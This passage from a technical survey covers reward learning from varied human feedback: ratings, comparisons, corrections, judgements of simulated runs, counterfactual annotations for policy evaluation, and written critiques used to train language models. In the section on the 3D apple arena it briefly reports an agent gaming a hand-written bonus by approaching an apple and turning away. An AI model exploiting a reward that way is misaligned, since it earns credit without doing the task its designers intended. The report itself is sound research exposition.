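Real trainers make mistakes, so Metz and colleagues repeated the tests with random errors in the feedback. They added noise to ratings and descriptions in proportion to the range of possible scores. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying returns and reversed the preference if the noise changed which return was higher, so pairs with similar returns flipped more often. For demonstrations, they altered the recorded states and actions.

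Descriptions were the most robust to noise, both in their correlation with the true reward and in the performance of the agents trained with them. The correlations for ratings and comparisons fell more sharply. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise kept the reward model from relying too much on nearly equal pairs.

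All this noise was random, so the tests don't cover systematic errors, which are more harmful. Metz and colleagues note that their noise may understate human error in comparisons, since people also misclick or misunderstand the task. The altered demonstrations are even less realistic, because nobody reran the simulator to see where the altered actions would have led.

The ranking of the types may also depend on the amount of feedback. When Metz and colleagues used smaller samples of their data, comparisons remained relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions lost more of their effectiveness. The test was somewhat unfair to descriptions, because the program had formed the groups for the full dataset and didn't form broader ones for the smaller samples. But small samples are the relevant case for most human trainers. Christiano and colleagues, for example, trained their backflip with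 900 comparisons rather than 10,000.

Different kinds of feedback might make up for each other's weaknesses, so Metz and colleagues also trained agents on an ensemble, the combined predictions of all six reward models. They put the predictions on a common scale and averaged them. In another version, they gave more weight to models that were more certain. Each reward model consisted of several overlapping sub-models, and the spread σ of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty:

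$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i \hat r_i / \sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

Suppose the model trained on corrections predicts 1.0 with a spread of 0.2, and the one trained on ratings predicts −0.5 with a spread of 0.8. The plain average is 0.25, but weighting each prediction by the inverse of its spread gives 0.70. This weighting helps only if predictions with a small spread are usually right. Sub-models trained on the same feedback can all make the same mistake, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates may have been inaccurate.

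In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the ensemble matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse. The HalfCheetah result is less impressive than it sounds, because the ensemble used six datasets while each single reward model used only one. The ensemble may still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which type of feedback will work best.

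Choosing feedback types carefully may work better than averaging all of them. In earlier HalfCheetah tests with feedback on single steps, corrections were the weakest type, and every pair of types without corrections produced better agents than either type did alone.

### What the simulated trainers knew

The success of descriptions depends heavily on how the program defined them. The 10,000 segments had up to 50 steps each, so the 10,000 groups held up to 500,000 steps in total, and each description was the average of about 50 true rewards. This is close to giving the model the reward function. A rating, by comparison, was one of ten scores for a whole segment, and the model had to infer which steps accounted for the score.

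Descriptive preferences are a fairer test because they contain no numbers. They still did about as well as descriptions, which suggests that much of the advantage came from judging single situations instead of whole runs. But they too used the true reward of each situation. A person usually can't tell whether one position of a robot's legs is worth more than another. People can say that wet floors are dangerous, but that remark covers far more than one of these groups and doesn't include an accurate number.

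The corrections were also unlike human ones. A trainer who corrects the delivery robot changes only its turn at one junction. In the benchmark, an expert agent redid the whole segment from the same starting state, and the program kept the new run only if its true return was higher. Since the two runs could differ at every step, comparing them revealed little about where the mistake was. Demonstrations used the same expert runs, but paired them with random behaviour instead of the original segments. Any difference between corrections and demonstrations therefore comes only from the worse run in each pair, and can't show whether people teach better by correcting or by demonstrating.

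Finally, Metz and colleagues matched the number of items of each feedback type, not the effort of producing them. In a user study in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. At that pace, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons would take about 19 hours. Steering a robot through 10,000 corrected runs would take far longer, and nobody could write 10,000 descriptions with accurate numbers.

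Designers therefore can't use the benchmark to choose which type of feedback to collect. It does show that two standard losses are enough to train useful reward models from all six types, at least when feedback is plentiful and mostly right, so there is no technical reason to collect only comparisons. The finding that correlation with the true reward is a poor guide to an agent's performance still holds, since it concerns what happens after the reward model is trained. The Walker2d results also still show that adding more kinds of feedback doesn't always help.

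### The case for better ratings

Scalar feedback can be more informative than the good or bad mark that researchers often compare with rich feedback. A rating from 0 to 10 can provide up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, while naming the right exit out of four provides 2. In practice, a rating provides less than this maximum because people don't use the scale consistently.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured how inconsistent people's feedback is. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100, which the workers weren't told. On the second viewing, workers in the good-or-bad group gave the same answer 76% of the time, while those in the 0-to-10 group gave the same rating only 25%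 of the time. The second group came within one point of their earlier rating 58% of the time, and within two points 78% of the time.

The ratings were not clearly less reliable than the marks, even though they were allowed to differ by two points. If all ratings were equally common, a worker who answered at random would come within two points only about 40% of the time, but would repeat a good or bad mark 50% of the time. The ratings also took hardly any longer, with the whole session averaging just under 30 minutes in both groups.

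Ratings are harder to use because people have different standards. If a generous trainer never rates below 6, a system that treats everything above 5 as praise will never register criticism. Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY, sorts each person's ratings into a high and a low group as they arrive. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new rating in whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart. Ratings in the high group count as praise, and those in the low group, such as the generous trainer's 6s, count as criticism. How strongly a rating counts depends on its position relative to both groups.

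Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and tested it on a real robot. Agents trained on filtered ratings scored on average 4.2 points higher than agents trained on marks, on a scale from −50 to 14. Without the filter, agents trained on ratings did no better than those trained on marks, so the extra detail helped only after the system adjusted for each person's habits. Yu and colleagues developed the filter using the same workers' feedback, so it still needs testing on new people.

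White and colleagues use ratings to train a reward model. They rescale each run's predicted return to a number R̃ between 0 and 1 and divide that range into one interval per rating. If the interval for rating *i* runs from Bᵢ to Bᵢ₊₁, the model gives that rating the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

where *k* reflects how consistent the trainer is. With only "bad" and "good", a boundary at 0.5 and k = 10, a run with R̃ = 0.75 has a 92% chance of being rated good. The system places the boundaries so that each interval contains as many runs as the trainer gave that rating. This allows for strict and generous trainers. Training then makes the actual ratings as probable as possible.

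In the user study, 20 people spent half an hour giving ratings and another half hour giving comparisons. White and colleagues report that agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. People found rating less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. The study is evidence that judging one clip is quicker than comparing two, but it didn't test whether a finer scale helps, because the only ratings allowed were "good" and "bad". The evidence for finer scales comes from one of the researchers, who trained a simulated running robot with two to eight rating levels, three times for each number of levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. With simulated trainers, more levels helped in one task and hurt in another.

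One weakness of this loss is that it pulls all runs with the same rating towards the middle of their interval, even if some are better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this by using only the order of the ratings. Their method, R4, picks one run from each rating level, ranks these runs by predicted return and compares each rank with the rating:

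$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\text{rank}(\xi_i) - \text{rating}(\xi_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose the trainer rates a slip on the wet floor 0, a slow delivery 1 and a quick, safe delivery 2. If the model ranks the slip above the slow delivery, the ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so R4 uses a smoothed version so that training can find small changes that improve the order. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that put the rating levels in the right order. With random errors, the right order still gives the best fit as long as better runs receive higher ratings on average.

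The first tests of R4 used simulated trainers. In four of six robot tasks, agents trained with R4 earned significantly more reward than those trained with White and colleagues' method or with any of three methods based on comparisons. All the methods received the same number of ratings or comparisons. Because each comparison involves two clips, a human trainer would have had to watch twice as many clips to make the comparisons as to give the ratings.

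In the human test, eight people, seven of whom had a background in computing, rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose their own scale and used between 4 and 12 levels, some of which contained only a single clip. With 100 ratings per person and task, the hopping robot reached an average return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White and colleagues' method. The arm also did better with R4. The test shows that R4 makes better use of human ratings than the earlier method, but it does not show whether ratings are the best feedback to ask people for, because nobody gave comparisons or marks.

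Given these results, good or bad marks are too weak a baseline for judging richer feedback. The benchmark of Metz and colleagues used ratings with ten levels, but trained the reward model on them with plain squared error. A loss such as R4's might have reduced the ratings' disadvantage. None of the three studies of ratings asked people for corrections, so they don't show how many careful ratings one correction is worth.

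## Judging behaviour that has not happened

A trainer normally can't rate or correct a run until the agent has carried it out, which is dangerous if the run could damage a robot or injure a patient. Trainers can instead judge simulated runs, so that the agent learns about dangers before encountering them in reality. An expert can also go through records of past decisions and estimate what would have happened if someone had decided differently. People use these estimates to choose between finished policies and to check whether one is good enough to use, not to train a policy.

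### Simulated runs as questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. It starts with a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The system usually learns this model from recordings of behaviour, without any rewards. To simulate a run, it picks a starting state and an action, predicts the next state, picks another action, and so on. The world model also gives a measure of how realistic a run τ is:

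$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The trainer watches the simulated run and labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the system averages their predictions and converts them into a reward. In one task, a good step was worth 1, an unsafe step −10 and a neutral step 0. A step with a 70% chance of being good, 10% unsafe and 20% neutral then has a reward of 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so even a small chance of danger can make the reward negative.

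Most random runs would teach the system little, so it searches for four kinds of run. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

- The networks disagree about the run, for example because some predict "good" for a damp floor and others predict "unsafe".
- The predicted reward is very high. If the reward model has wrongly learned that speed is all that matters, the trainer sees the robot racing through a puddle and can label it unsafe before any real robot tries it.
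- The predicted reward is very low. This adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary driving.
- The run is unlike anything the trainer has labelled so far.

If J(τ) measures how well a run fits one of these descriptions, the system looks for the run that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where λ sets the importance of realism. With a large λ, the trainer sees only ordinary driving. With λ = 0, the trainer may see a robot halfway through a wall and have no idea how to label it. After each round of labels, the system retrains the reward model and searches again. When the trainer is satisfied, the agent goes to work in the real environment, where it uses the world model to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

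A simulated trainer gave all the labels in the tests. In one test, the agent had to cross a flat map to a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the final evaluation. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. In two comparison methods, the trainer labelled only runs that an agent had carried out from the training start. Those runs rarely reached the trap, so the reward models learned nothing about it, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time.

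The test was easier than it sounds because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement themselves, and each simulated run was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. The system could therefore request feedback on the trap without knowing how to get there. ReQueST also did better than the comparison methods only when the agent started the final test from a different place than in training. When the starting point was the same, it did no better and sometimes did worse.

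A car-racing game tested ReQueST more fully, because it had to learn the world model from images of random driving. It again did better than the comparison methods, which seldom produced queries about driving off the road. Only realistic runs worked well here, whereas the map task had required unrealistic ones to be allowed. But random driving can itself take a car off the road, so some of the danger had only moved to the stage where the system collects recordings. Reddy and colleagues point out that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the risky driving need not be repeated for each, and that safe demonstrations by people could replace it.

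### A test with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, took up that suggestion and also had people judge the simulated runs. Their agent moved through a 3D arena with a first-person view and had to eat three apples. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

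Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings, each up to about 15 seconds long, trained a world model that predicts video frames. A contractor then watched simulated clips and used a mouse to draw a curve for each one, showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve had to rise gradually as the agent approached an apple and drop straight to the minimum when it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The system chose another 200 for their very high or very low predicted reward. Drawing all 700 curves took 10 hours and produced about 25,000 reward values.

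The baseline was R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward. Even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes during exploration. The trained ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its runs.

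Most of the 170 hours of human work went into the world model. Judging behaviour took only 10 hours, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves. The form of the feedback also mattered. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the labels good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. "Good" meant eating an apple, which happened in only about 10 of the 500 random clips, whereas a curve was informative whenever an apple was in view.

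The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus for a sudden drop from a high predicted reward, as happens when the agent eats an apple and it disappears. But the agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and then turning sharply away.

In another version of the task, the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined R2D2's reward. R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, but it had an advantage in this comparison because its reward came from the contractors' curves and did not depend on the distance between the blocks.

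Rahtz and colleagues also chose some settings of the reward model by testing agents in the real arena. They acknowledge that nobody could do this where a fall has serious consequences.

### What the world model has to show

A trainer can label a danger only if the simulated run shows it, but the world model's training data need not include an accident. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor fell, trained a new world model and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. The remaining recordings showed the edge, and the contractors had marked being close to it as bad.

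Even if a world model's training recordings never show the delivery robot slipping, the model can still simulate it rolling onto a wet floor, and the trainer knows it may slip. But if all the recordings come from dry days, every simulated corridor will be dry, and the trainer will never be able to give feedback on wet floors.

Some dangers give no warning, as in an example from Rahtz and colleagues where a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and nothing looks wrong until it opens its gripper. They suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the world model will generalise to porcelain ones.

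The simulated video also has to be clear enough to judge. In the arena, apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and long clips could become a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible in the first frame, the world model put them in arbitrary places. The contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when they couldn't tell what was happening, so a danger hidden by blur would have counted as harmless. None of the world models was accurate enough to establish in simulation that a finished agent was safe. Where an accurate simulator already exists, it can replace the learned model, as in the version of ReQueST that *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) uses for comparison.

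### Estimating a policy's value from old records

A hospital that is considering a new rule for dosing a drug may have no simulator at all, but it does have records of past treatment. The standard way to estimate the new rule's value from such records is importance sampling. It gives more weight to a recorded decision if the new policy would make that decision more often than the old one did. If π_b is the old policy, π_e the new one and *N* the number of records, the estimate for a single decision is

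$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

This works because the old probabilities cancel out. Action *a* makes up a share π_b(a|s) of the records for state *s*. If R(s,a) is its average reward, the estimate for that state is on average

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\,R(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)$$

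which is the value of the new policy there.

Suppose the delivery robot has reached the wet junction 100 times. It went straight 80 times, with an average return of −1, and right 20 times, with a return of 5 each time. The new policy would go straight 10% of the time and right 90% of the time. Each run straight ahead then has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each right turn has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The estimate is

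$$\frac{80 \times 0.125 \times (-1) + 20 \times 4.5 \times 5}{100} = 4.4$$

This is correct, since 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4. But the estimate depends heavily on the 20 runs in which the robot turned right. If the robot had happened to turn right 15 times, the estimate would have been 3.3, and with 25 right turns it would have been 5.5, even though every right turn earned the same return.

If the old policy always went straight, the method fails altogether. The recorded runs contain no right turns to weight, so the estimate is 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1. It leaves out the 4.5 that right turns would contribute, and recording more runs under the old policy won't correct this.

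### Adding an expert's estimates

In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose filling gaps in recorded data with counterfactual annotations. An expert looks at a recorded case and estimates the reward that would have followed a different action. The expert doesn't have to know which action is best, unlike a trainer who tells an agent what it should have done.

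Adding an annotation to the data as if it were another record gives wrong answers even when the expert is right. In an example from Tang and Wiens, two situations are equally common, and the reward is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, regardless of the action. Every policy is therefore worth 0.5. The data contain one record of each situation, both with the action "up", and an expert correctly annotates the first with a reward of 1 for "down". Treating the annotation as a third record makes the first situation look twice as common as the second, and makes the old policy appear to have chosen "down" half the time in the first. For a new policy that chooses "down" in the first situation and "up" in the second, the annotation has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and a reward of 1, the first record has a weight of 0, and the second record has a reward of 0. The weighted rewards of the three entries therefore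 average 2/3 instead of 0.5.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by making each record share its weight with its annotations. If w^a is the share for action *a*, the shares for one record add up to 1. The record then contributes

$$\sum_a w^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a \mid s)}\,c^a$$

where c^a is the real reward for the action taken and the annotation for any other action. The new denominator π_b⁺ is the average share of weight that action *a* receives in state *s*, whether from real records or from annotations. In the example, the first situation now contributes 1 and the second 0, so the average is 0.5, as it should be.

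If the expert annotates every untried action and all the shares are equal, the formula reduces to the sum of π_e(a|s) c^a. For the robot that has always gone straight, correct annotations of 5 for turning right make this sum 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4.

The expert's task is much harder when there is a series of decisions, because the expert has to estimate the total future reward if the patient receives the untried treatment now and the new policy makes every later decision. A clinician can more plausibly judge what would happen if ordinary care followed the untried treatment. Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of annotation in a simulator of patients with sepsis, and also tried correcting the annotations that assume ordinary care with a rough model built from the records.

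| Method | Typical error in a policy's value | Correct on whether the new policy beats the old |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Ideal annotations added as extra records | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Ideal annotations with shared weights | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Annotations that assume ordinary care, shared weights | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| The same after correction | 0.028 | 90.1% |

Even perfect annotations were worse than none when used wrongly, but annotations helped a great deal when used properly, even if they were answers to a slightly different question from the ideal one. But the simulator supplied all the annotations, one for every alternative at every step. With eight possible treatments, that means seven judgements per recorded decision. If some are missing, Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the available annotations to fill in the rest, which improved the estimates in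 their tests.

### Biased experts and noisy experts

An expert's annotations can be biased (too high or too low on average), noisy (scattered around their average), or both. Suppose the robot has gone straight 100 times and an expert annotates each run with the return for turning right, which is really 5. An expert who always says 7 produces an estimate of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 7 = 6.2 instead of 4.4, and more annotations wouldn't change that. An expert who says 3 or 7 with equal probability is right on average, and the resulting estimate is typically off by about 0.18 with 100 annotations and by about 0.018 with 10,000.

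Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, looked for a way to use annotations that doesn't pass on the expert's bias. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which combines importance sampling with a reward model R̂ fitted to the records:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's prediction for the new policy. The second corrects that prediction using the difference between it and real rewards. Annotations can help fit the reward model, compute the correction, or both. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, if the annotations are biased, the estimate is still right on average only when they are used just to fit the reward model.

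To see why, suppose the robot again turned right in 20 of 100 runs, and an expert annotates the untried action in every run. The annotations are correct for going straight but are all 7 for turning right. The reward model learns from a separate batch of runs with the same mix. For turning right, that batch contains 20 real returns of 5 and 80 annotations of 7, so the reward model predicts their average, 6.6. For the new policy, it predicts 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 6.6 = 5.84.

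The real right turns earned 1.6 less than predicted. They have a weight of 4.5 and make up a fifth of the runs, so the correction is −0.2 × 4.5 × 1.6 = −1.44, and the estimate is 4.4 again. If the correction also includes the annotations, with equal shares, the average is 6.6, the same as the prediction, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 5.84.

Even biased annotations can therefore be useful in the reward model. With 15 right turns instead of 20, this estimate would be 4.8, compared with 3.3 from plain importance sampling. With 25 right turns, it would be 4.0, compared with 5.5.

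However, the guarantee holds only if the old policy has taken every action that the new one might take, and the estimator uses the correct probabilities for both policies. If the robot never turned right, the data contain no right turns that could reveal the expert's mistake, and the estimate is 6.2. When the guarantee holds, plain importance sampling is also right on average, so the annotations only make the estimate steadier. Experts are needed most for actions that nobody has tried, but the estimate for those actions is only as accurate as the expert's annotations.

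Mandyam and colleagues added controlled amounts of bias and noise to the annotations in two simulators, one of phone prompts to exercise and the other of sepsis treatment. Bias increased the error much more than noise did, especially when annotations were used in the correction. When annotations were used only in the reward model, the error changed little and was lower than or close to that of the best alternatives.

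Another experiment used hospital records of patients given potassium through a drip. The records came from patients without kidney disease, and the new policy was how doctors had treated patients with the disease. OpenAI's language model o1 supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, using them only in the reward model gave the lowest error of all the methods. More annotations reduced the error at first, then made no difference. The methods that used annotations in the correction still had high errors.

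### Annotations from language models

Neither CANDOR nor the work of Tang and Wiens used annotations from human experts, whose time is expensive. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) proposed having language models write the annotations instead, and tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on hospital records of potassium and sodium treatment.

The language model doesn't estimate the reward directly. It reads a summary of the patient's condition and a short passage of medical guidance, and then predicts the patient's potassium or sodium level after a dose that the patient did not receive. A fixed formula turns the level into a reward. The reward is 1 inside the normal range and falls off smoothly outside it. Above the upper limit *b*, for example, a level of *x* earns

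$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-b}{2.5}\right)^2\right)$$

CANDOR sets the upper limit for potassium at 5, but a level of 6 still scores 0.92. A prediction can therefore be wrong by a whole unit and hardly change the annotation. This makes the language model's task easier, but it also makes the reward a rough measure of how a patient is doing.

Predictions about untried doses can't be checked against the records, so Mandyam and colleagues checked predictions for the doses that patients received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.89 at predicting the right range for potassium, and between 0.74 and 0.81 for sodium. A model could do well on this check by predicting how such patients usually fare, even if it couldn't predict how much the dose matters. The model with the lowest scores for sodium, o3-mini, was among those whose annotations improved the estimates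 most.

The annotations helped most where the records were least informative about the new policy. When the records came from patients on low doses and the new policy gave high doses, annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When the records came from women and the new policy was the one used to treat men, the doses were nearly the same and there was little to improve.

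APRIL relies on the reward model alone, with no correction from real rewards, so any bias in the language model's predictions carries into the estimate. The researchers left out the correction because they had to estimate both policies' probabilities and didn't want errors there to distort the result. In the test with low and high doses, there would have been little real data to base a correction on anyway. Combining two language models didn't help. For potassium, averaging o1's and o3-mini's annotations gave a worse estimate than using o1's alone.

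The improvement levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. To decide when to stop, Mandyam and colleagues suggest measuring how evenly the real and annotated records cover the possible doses, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a \hat p(a)\ln \hat p(a)$$

where p̂(a) is the share of records with dose *a*. With four doses, *H* can be at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which it reaches when all four are equally common. Near that maximum, further annotations added little. The rule can save money, but it doesn't detect bad annotations, because a wrong prediction for a rare dose raises the entropy exactly as much as a right one.

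## Explanations and criticism in ordinary language

The feedback in the last few sections had to fit a form the designers chose in advance, such as a triple, a box on the screen or a pair of runs. A trainer might instead say, "That would be fine if the floor were dry, but go round when somebody has just mopped." This sentence gives a counterfactual state, a counterfactual action and a general rule, but most of the agents described so far could use it only after something had translated it into a form they accept. A language model can read it directly. If the comment is in the model's prompt (the text it responds to), its next answer often takes the comment into account. But the effect lasts only while the comment stays in the prompt, so the difficulty now is making it permanent.

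Researchers do this in three main ways:

- They turn the text into rewards and train on those.
- They train the model on answers together with the comments those answers received, and then ask it for an answer that would earn praise.
- They let the model reconsider its own attempt with the comment in view, and train it on what changes.

### Critiques and marks from human writers

In the 2023 paper *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Jérémy Scheurer and others used people's written critiques to train a model to write better summaries. A person critiqued the model's summary, and the model used the critique to write several revisions. The system kept the revision that best reflected the critique and trained the model to produce such summaries on the first attempt.

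In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Zeqiu Wu and others had annotators mark the irrelevant or false parts of an answer and note missing information. They trained a separate reward model to predict each kind of error, so the language model received penalties near the faulty passages instead of one score for the whole answer. The resulting model gave better answers than one trained on comparisons of whole answers.

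Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, object that such marks still reduce each aspect of a judgement to a number. The model can learn from a mark that a sentence is false, but not what would have been true.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give an example of the information lost when verbal feedback is reduced to a number. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become a score of 0.8. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, trains on the verbal feedback directly. Each training example contains an instruction *x*, a response *o* and the feedback *c* that the response received, and training maximizes the probability of the response given the instruction and feedback. Bad responses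 are also useful because they show the model what kind of response gets bad feedback.

After training, the user puts praise c⁺ into the prompt, such as "correct and clear". Ideally, the model then follows

$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o)$$

where π_ref is the original model and *p* is the probability that a response receives this praise. Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's routes. It originally goes straight 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, and the trainer calls 5% of the straight plans and 70% of the right-hand plans "quick and safe". The products are 0.04 and 0.14, so a model asked for a "quick and safe" plan goes right 78% of the time. In a second stage, the model answers prompts that contain praise, receives fresh feedback and trains on the feedback its answers actually earned.

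GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave all the feedback. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses one score per answer, reached 38.4% with scores from the same AI judge, so the comments worked about as well as the scores. The method still relies partly on scores, since Luo and colleagues used them to select the praise and chose the training examples by whether the answers were correct.

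The model learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, it got 68.5% of problems right when prompted with praise and 17.1% when prompted with a scathing review. But praise for being concise made its answers shorter and shorter and destabilized training, so the researchers removed comments about length. Comments in the style of an ordinary user led to 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

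### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to work out which words of an attempt were wrong. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model answers a question *x* with an attempt *y*, usually as one of several attempts at the same question.
2. The environment returns feedback *f*. For a programming task, this might be an error message and the input that caused it. If another attempt succeeded, *f* also includes that solution.
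3. The same model receives *x* and *f* in its prompt and goes through *y* again. It writes nothing new, but calculates how probable each token would be now that the feedback is in view.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these new ones.

Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback in its prompt the self-teacher, and the model without it the student. The advantage of a token y_t is

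$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} stands for all the earlier tokens in the attempt. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more probable and negative if it makes it less probable.

GRPO also samples several attempts, but it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose the route-planning model makes four attempts, one of which succeeds and earns a reward of 1. A failed attempt reads "Go straight to room 12", and the feedback is "The floor straight ahead is wet". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the two methods compare as follows:

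| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| straight | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | −0.25 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
| room | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.25 |
| right (instead of "straight") | 0.15 | 0.85 | +1.73 | none |

GRPO makes the whole sentence less likely, including the correct room number. SDPO changes only the choice of direction. It raises the probability of "right", even though the model didn't write that word and the trainer didn't mention it. The model inferred this counterfactual action from the reason the trainer gave. If all four attempts had failed, every GRPO advantage would have been zero, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

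To include such alternatives, SDPO compares the student's and self-teacher's probabilities at every position. It minimises

$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback. In practice, the method considers only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, plus one term for the rest. The self-teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. Without that precaution, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a programming benchmark was 36.1% instead of 49.3%.

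### What SDPO achieved

That benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. Test software gave the feedback. Starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

Error messages account for only part of this. In a shorter run, SDPO reached 39.9% with only the test software's output, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. The finer signal also helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that all its tokens again shared one number, SDPO did worse but still better than GRPO.

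SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. With an older model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right software tool, where the environment reported only whether an answer was correct. SDPO used the model's correct attempts as feedback on its failed ones. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% across five tasks and two models, and GRPO averaged about 67%. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models (59.9% to 56.8% and 55.8% to 52.8%) and in tool use with one of them (65.0% to 62.1%).

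### Problems the model had not seen

The programming result has a serious limitation. SDPO and GRPO both trained on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests, and the evaluation used the same problems with all the tests. The comparison was fair, but it measured performance on problems seen in training rather than general programming ability.

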